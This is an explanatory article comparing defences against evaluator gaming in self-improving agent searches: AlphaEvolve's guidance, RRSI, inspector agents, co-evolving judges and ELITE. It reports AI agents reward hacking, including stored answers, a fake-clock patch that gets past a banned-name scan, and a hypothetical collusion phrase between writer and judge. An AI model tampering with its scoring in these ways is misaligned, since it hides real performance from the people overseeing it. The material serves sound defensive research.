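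There is also good evidence that the inherited code contained real improvements. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that search had never used, up from 14.2% for the starting agent. The gain was smaller when an agent evolved on Polyglot was tested on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Agents had an unusual opportunity to hard-code answers, because the prompt used to propose each improvement included the private tests for a failed task. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that agents had done so. Stored answers for SWE-bench wouldn't have helped on Polyglot anyway, so the flaws that the audit flagged must have coexisted with real gains, at least in this lineage.

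Luna assigned 59% of its findings in Hyperagents to evaluation, even though the agents couldn't alter how the search evaluated or selected them. Some of these findings may concern the agents' own measurements. The agents wrote code to track performance across generations and kept notes on which versions had worked and why. A mistake in either could lead the agents to make misguided edits later without affecting the official score. Other findings may be in the wrong category, since Luna identified the right part of the process for only about 54% of the planted tampering it found.

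Such flaws could spread beyond a single search. When Zhang and colleagues moved only the evolved procedure for editing agents to a new task, grading maths solutions, it produced agents that gained 0.620 on the test score. The gain was 0.630 when they moved the whole evolved agent and 0.100 when they moved only the part that solves tasks. The useful changes were in the editing procedure, so flaws in it might transfer too, though nobody has tested this.

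### How far to trust the rates

Luna's error rates on planted edits don't translate directly into error rates on real iterations. Luna flagged 84.6% of ADAS's iterations. If each tampered iteration had contained one case, and Luna had found 74.9% of them, it would have flagged only about 75% of the iterations even if all of them had been tampered with. Many iterations may have contained several cases, or the real cases may have been easier to spot than the planted ones. Luna may also have raised more false alarms than the test suggested.

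The last possibility matters because the 6.3% applies to each harmless planted edit, and an iteration can contain many edits. If Luna wrongly flagged each harmless edit at that rate, it would flag 48% of clean iterations with ten edits. Ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms, since the planted ones were made to resemble tampering. But the test didn't penalise false alarms elsewhere in the surrounding code, so it doesn't show whether they do. The team also inspected a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, which is a more relevant check.

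Edit size could therefore explain part of the ranking. AFlow changes a short workflow built from ready-made parts, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can change many files at once, which gives an auditor more to object to. ADAS has a narrower search space than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it writes a whole function each time, so a large part of each new agent may count as changed.

AFlow's low rate fits the claimed trade-off, but ADAS's high rate doesn't. The systems' ranking also depends on the measure. By findings per iteration, the Darwin Gödel Machine comes first and Hyperagents, which can edit more, comes third. A fairer comparison would also exclude flagged edits whose removal doesn't lower the score.

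## Which restrictions remove exploits without removing improvements?

Designers can reduce exploits by narrowing what a search may edit or by being stricter about which high scores count. Narrowing makes some exploits impossible, but it also rules out every legitimate design that depends on a forbidden edit. Stricter selection leaves the search space open, so it has to catch exploits after the search has produced them.

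### Fencing off part of the code

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its guidance for AlphaEvolve users, relies heavily on restricting the search. The user marks the part of the program that the search may rewrite, called an EVOLVE-BLOCK, and a check confirms that the rest of the code hasn't changed. A scan then looks for seven Python names that can give a program access to the computer or to its own internals: `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. A program that uses any of them gets no score.

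In the sorting example, the editable block would contain the sorting function but not the timer. An edit that divides every duration by a thousand would fail the check, and the search would lose no sorting methods, since none needs to change the timer. Marking the block is not enough without the check. In the search for cache-eviction rules described earlier, the designers marked an editable block but nothing enforced it, and one exploit changed code outside it.

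The list of banned names is a weaker defence. A sorting program that shares a process with the timer can still install a fake clock with the line `time.perf_counter = fake_clock`, which contains none of the seven names. It can also build the list with a false length without using any of them. Running the program in a separate process and passing back only plain numbers would stop both tricks. AlphaEvolve leaves this to its users. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that AlphaEvolve only proposes programs and receives scores, while users run the evaluator wherever they like.

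The ban also excludes legitimate programs. A sorting program might use `os` to count the processor's cores and divide the work among them, or `exec` to generate a routine for one type of record. A search for a mathematical construction probably doesn't need these, but coding agents constantly work with files and commands. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes a useful edit that finds a repository's tests by scanning its files with `os.walk` instead of calling a model. The ban would have rejected this edit. A model told about the ban could have used another library, but an exploit could use that library as well.

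Google Cloud also recommends some checks on behaviour. Running a program twice on the same input exposes one that scored well by chance, but it also rejects legitimate randomised methods unless they fix their random seed. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer, although a legitimate program can sort ten numbers just as quickly. Putting the scoring code in a file that the model can't read may reduce gaming. It did so in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it didn't stop node 114 from gaming the score.

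Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* warns against restricting the search space too much. If AlphaEvolve could produce only one-parameter linear regressions, an ordinary grid search would suffice.

### Penalties and hard gates

A designer can penalize a kind of program instead of forbidding it. Suppose the score is the number of lists sorted per second, minus 100 for each list returned out of order. A program that returns all 50 lists untouched might handle 20,000 a second. It loses 5,000 points and still scores 15,000, far more than radix sort's 300. The penalty would have to exceed 394 per list to put radix sort ahead, and it would have to be larger still to stop a faster cheat.

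Google Cloud lists this among its main risks and recommends a much larger penalty. Its page on optimisation targets has a better remedy, which is to take correctness out of the score and give any wrong program a failure score, however fast it is. The page calls this the "primary defense" against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a failure score of −10,000 or lower, which makes AlphaEvolve ignore the program. The evaluator can also return failure logs for people to read, but AlphaEvolve doesn't use them to guide the search. This closes one route to gaming that was open in the search that found insecure code with a perfect security score, because the model there could read the evaluator's raw error messages.

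A hard gate can also block improvements. An unfinished radix sort that misorders 2 of the 50 lists gets the same failure score as a program that does nothing, even if one more edit would fix it, and a search that discards failures may never make that edit. This is a good reason to follow Google Cloud's advice to use penalties for softer constraints. A gate can also miss exploits that its tests don't detect. The program with stored answers passes because it returns all 50 lists in the correct order.

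### Leaving the space open

Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), a method from Xia and colleagues, lets the search edit any part of the harness but restricts how the search uses its scores. In statistics, regularisation means limiting a model's complexity so that it doesn't fit noise in its data. RRSI applies the same idea to a series of edits.

The margin for chance, $\delta$, is the variation in the unchanged harness's score that also tells RRSI when a search has stalled. In each round, a model reads an analysis of the failed runs and a record of earlier edits, including their purpose, their effect on score and cost, and whether the search kept them. It then proposes two candidates. In round $t$ of $T$, each candidate may combine at most

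$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}$$

separate edits, rounded to a whole number. In an experiment with legal tasks, this budget shrank from three edits in the first of 20 rounds to two halfway through and one at the end. Early candidates can therefore combine changes that only work together, while later ones make it clear which edit changed the score. If the search stalls, it reserves one of the two candidates for a part of the harness that no earlier edit has touched.

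A critic (another language model) reads the code changes before the search scores them. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark, as well as code that does nothing. A candidate rejected for leaking benchmark details therefore never gets the inflated score that would lead the search to favor it.

The candidates that remain must pass two numerical tests. A candidate $H'$ needs a score of at least

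$$\hat S(H') \ge S^* - \delta$$

where $S^*$ is the best score so far, so that a series of small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. If its gain $\Delta S$ over the current harness exceeds $\delta$, the relative increase in tokens, $\Delta C$, must also satisfy

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S$$

In the coding experiment, a candidate could use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional success in 178 runs. One candidate had seven more successes, so it could use up to 185% more tokens, and it passed using 130% more. Smaller gains within the margin for chance did not count, so candidates with those gains had to save tokens or introduce a new type of component, such as a tool or a memory.

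The last step is pruning. If no edit to a component has raised the score in the past four or five rounds, the search prompts the model to remove the unproductive code.

### Better results on unfamiliar benchmarks

Xia and colleagues evolved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. They tested the result on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three unfamiliar benchmarks of professional work:

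| Version | Tasks used in the search | Unfamiliar benchmarks | Other legal tasks | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 86.9 | 1.56 |
| Unregularised search | 92.8 | 40.3 | 88.9 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 89.2 | 2.42 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 88.8 | 2.69 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 | 88.7 | 3.59 |

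The unregularised search gained 3.4 points on the tasks it was selected on but only 0.6 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the selection tasks and 3.9 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. All versions could edit the same code and used the same model, tasks, and numbers of rounds and candidates. This is the strongest evidence so far that designers don't have to narrow an open space to get improvements that transfer, because changing the rules for proposing and accepting edits was enough. Extra computation can't explain RRSI's advantage over the unregularised search, since RRSI's harness used about a third fewer tokens. A second run of RRSI scored 43.7 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, so its result doesn't look like luck.

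Other methods that started from the same harness overfitted to the tasks used in the search. Meta-Harness scored 93.0 on those tasks and 40.6 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. It had added a 730-word work method that closely followed the legal benchmark's grading scheme and told the model that its files would be graded against a strict rubric. A method called TTHE scored 91.1 on the search tasks and 38.0 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, where the starting harness did better. It had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, including 1,000 that applied only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted only four of the 32 edits it scored. Those four made the agent check its finished files for general problems, such as a figure in the source documents that was missing from every finished file.

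None of this is obviously cheating. A lawyer might want an agent to cite the relevant rule and recommend a fix, whether or not a rubric rewards it. On the 40 other legal tasks, the unregularised harness scored 88.9 and RRSI's scored 89.2, almost the same. Someone who only wanted a legal assistant would gain little from RRSI except lower costs. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark also did not show that most of the improvement would disappear elsewhere.

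### Why these rules don't stop tampering

Xia and colleagues measured overfitting, and their rules seem poorly suited to preventing tampering. An edit that makes the evaluator record a perfect score would fit any budget because it counts as a single edit. Its gain would be far above the margin for chance, and it would add no tokens. Pruning might eventually target it because it can't produce any further gain, but removing it would drop the score below $S^* - \delta$, the floor that protects the search from small losses, so the search would keep the exploit. For the same reason, the search would reject every harness that doesn't tamper with the evaluator.

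The remaining restriction is the critic, and there is little published evidence of how well it works. In the coding experiment, it screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright because the component changed was not the one declared. The experiments removed the rules only in groups, so they don't show how much the critic contributed on its own.

RRSI can also reject real improvements. In the coding experiment, it rejected an edit that raised the score by 1.69 points and the cost by 26%. The gain was within the margin for chance but may have been real. The floor is more of a problem when a search is on a plateau. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage twice passed through an agent that scored below its parent, and RRSI would have rejected any such step that fell more than $\delta$ below the best score. Early in a search, combining several edits in one candidate can get past such a dip,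 but by the end each candidate has only one edit.

### A second agent that inspects the winners

Vesper, the system behind the circle-packing experiments of Ishibashi and colleagues, also doesn't restrict the search space. After a program gets a score, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and a suspected exploit can't become a parent.

With GPT-5.2-codex, the screened runs contained none of the impossible scores above ten billion that appeared without screening, so the inspector seems to have caught the blatant exploits. But it didn't lead to better packings. These are the best valid scores, from two runs per condition:

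| Model that wrote the programs | Database of past attempts | With inspection | Without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

After Ishibashi and colleagues removed the impossible scores (those above 3), the best score with detection was lower than the best score without it in three of the four comparisons, and never higher. Their claim that detection helped the stronger model holds only if the impossible scores count against the runs without detection.

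They attribute the losses with the weaker model to inspection using tokens that could have gone to new programs. This explanation fits GPT-5.2-codex better, since it produced about a quarter fewer programs with inspection. GPT-5.1-codex-mini produced only 3% to 8% fewer, so chance may explain much of its loss.

The inspector flagged none of the programs written by GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This is plausible, since the weaker model's unscreened runs had no impossible scores either. But the inspector was also GPT-5.1-codex-mini, so it was checking a stronger model's work as well as its own, and it may have missed subtle exploits in both. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often it missed exploits or raised false alarms.

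Missed exploits matter more in a long search than in a single review. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 75% of planted tampering in the audit described earlier. If an inspector with that accuracy faced ten different exploits and its mistakes were independent, it would miss at least one 94% of the time. A single missed exploit may be enough to spoil the result of a greedy search. For circle packing, a cheaper and more reliable defence would be an evaluator that makes its own copy of the coordinates, checks that no circles overlap or leave the square, and sums the radii itself. An inspector is more useful when nobody can write such a test.

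### Replacing the evaluator during the search

The longer a search runs against a fixed evaluator, the more chances it has to find the evaluator's weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve too. One program contains an agent that does the work, such as writing research papers, and an agent that judges that work, and the search can edit both.

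An evaluator that changed constantly would make scores meaningless, so the search runs in stages. During a stage, one frozen copy of the judge scores all the papers. Other versions of the judge evolve alongside the writers, and the search tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the stage, a new judge takes over if it has a higher value of

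$$\mathrm{BB}_\epsilon = \text{the } \epsilon\text{-quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$$

where $S$ and $F$ are its right and wrong answers on the anchor and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. This is a cautious estimate of accuracy that favours judges with more evidence behind them. A judge with 9 right answers out of 10 gets 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73.

When a new judge replaces the old one, the search erases every score that depended on the old judge. A writer that had learned to fool the old judge keeps its code but loses the scores that led the search to choose it often as a parent. This makes its exploits less likely to be passed on, at least if they worked on only one judge. Because the stages double in length, even rescoring everything at each change would add at most two evaluations for every one in the original budget.

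By the end of a test in which the judge was held fixed, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the dataset. The writer's papers may have been good, but the judge was right only 78% of the time on the anchor, so the writer had probably learned to exploit its errors.

### What co-evolution gained

A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by writing agents from the co-evolving search. It accepted 21.8% of the papers by agents from a similar search with a fixed judge, at about the same cost. Acceptance rose with all four reviewers, including three that didn't come from the co-evolving search, so the gain didn't come only from exploiting that search's own judge. But no person read the papers, and automated reviewers may share the same weaknesses.

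In coding, the new evaluator was a code reviewer that supplemented the benchmark's tests. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best co-evolved agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), while the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%). This comparison is based on one search of each kind, and the co-evolving search used more tokens to find its best agent (587 million, compared with 429 million).

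The code reviewer's verdicts are unlikely to explain the gain. Iacob and colleagues checked them against the test results and found that every reviewer except the last accepted 82% to 100% of the failing patches. The search found its best coder while one of these lenient reviewers was in place. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of working ones. The gain may instead have come from code the coder and the reviewer shared, since an edit for one could improve the other. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% modified shared parts.

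### The anchor as a new target

The anchor scores judges the way a benchmark scores agents in an ordinary search. Iacob and colleagues prove that every replacement judge raises the anchor score if they compare judges exactly on the full anchor. But that guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor. They acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets judges drift, and that even a good one limits judges to its standards.

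Putting the writer and the judge in the same program also allows an exploit that isn't possible with a fixed judge. A single edit could make the writer add an unusual phrase to its papers and make the judge accept any paper that contains it. The judge's anchor score wouldn't change, because no anchor paper contains the phrase. If the same version of the judge also had a real improvement, it could replace the current judge with the exploit intact. Iacob and colleagues report no such case, but the anchor alone wouldn't reveal one.

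As a partial defence, some searches rewarded new judges for rejecting papers that the outgoing judge had accepted. With this rule, the search found a judge that accepted machine-written and human papers at similar rates, whereas the judge from the fixed-evaluator search was 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to accept the machine-written ones. The new judge was less accurate on human papers, at 80% compared with 88%. The rule also creates another proxy, because it rewards a judge for rejecting any paper in the pool, even a good one. A judge could therefore do well by recognising machine-written prose and ignoring the science, and writers could then improve their scores by changing their style.

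### Removing the benchmark score

Ren and colleagues go further and remove the benchmark from the search. In their method, ELITE, a model reads an agent's code and suggests seven improvements. ELITE then builds seven versions from the same parent, each with one of the improvements. A model compares the versions and combines compatible parts into one new agent. In one case, one version reported whether a command had failed and another could read very long outputs, and the combined agent did both.

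The new agent replaces its parent if it passes some basic checks, for example that the code compiles and the agent can call its tools. No benchmark result affects the choice. After ten rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents had these scores:

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
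| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| A model picks one of the seven versions | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Benchmark scores pick one of the seven | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE without the basic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

The two Gödel machines used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches and gained almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE did slightly worse on Pro but better on the other two benchmarks. An ELITE search cost about $8, compared with $45 and $30 for the Gödel machines.

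The fifth and sixth rows suggest that benchmark scores did not cause the other searches' poorer transfer. Both versions pick one of seven agents, one using a model's judgement and the other a benchmark score. Using the score added 8.4 points on Pro but made little difference elsewhere, gaining one task out of 50 on Verified and losing one on Polyglot. So ELITE's better transfer may come mostly from combining edits, although each of these two versions ran only once.

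A search that doesn't use a score can't favour an exploit for scoring well, but the model could still write an exploit or bad code. In one run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the agent's score on Pro, and the method had no way to detect this. Ren and colleagues didn't look for exploits, so the evidence here, as with RRSI, concerns transfer.

Without the basic checks, the final agent did worse than the starting one on all three benchmarks. But the checks are themselves a small evaluator, and in one run they rejected seven of 48 versions, six of them because of false alarms from a check on data types. They also limit which files an edit may change, so even this method narrows its search space a little.

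ELITE probably works best when a model can see what is wrong by reading the code. For example, the starting agent could edit a file only by replacing the whole thing, which any programmer would want to fix. A model might also suggest radix sort from reading the code, but it would need timings to tell whether a cutoff of 24 is faster than 28.

### The measures compared

Many of these measures can work together. For example, a search could lock its evaluator and still use RRSI's rules to choose among legitimate scores. Atinafu and Cohen found that locking the evaluator added about 25–31% to the runtime of active agents.

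| Measure | Exploit it stops | Exploit it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked evaluator | Edits to the scoring code | Stored answers and gaps in the tests | Longer runs |
| Check that code outside a marked block is unchanged | Edits to the timer's file | A fake clock installed while the program runs | Honest changes outside the block |
| Ban on risky functions | Simple ways to inspect or alter the running program | Tricks that need no banned name, such as a list with a false length | Honest code that needs the operating system |
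| Hard gate on correctness | Fast programs with wrong answers | Wrong answers that the tests miss | Unfinished designs that could lead to better ones |
| RRSI's rules | Lucky scores and costly instructions that fit one benchmark | Tampering that the critic misses | Small real gains and paths through lower scores |
| Inspection by a second agent | Blatant exploits, before they can become parents | Exploits that the inspector doesn't recognise | About a quarter fewer programs with the stronger model |
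| Evaluator that changes between stages | Tricks that work on only one judge | Tricks that the anchor doesn't test | Labelled examples and repeated scoring |
| No benchmark score in the search | Selection of exploits for their high scores | Harmful edits that pass the basic checks | No way to measure whether an edit helped |
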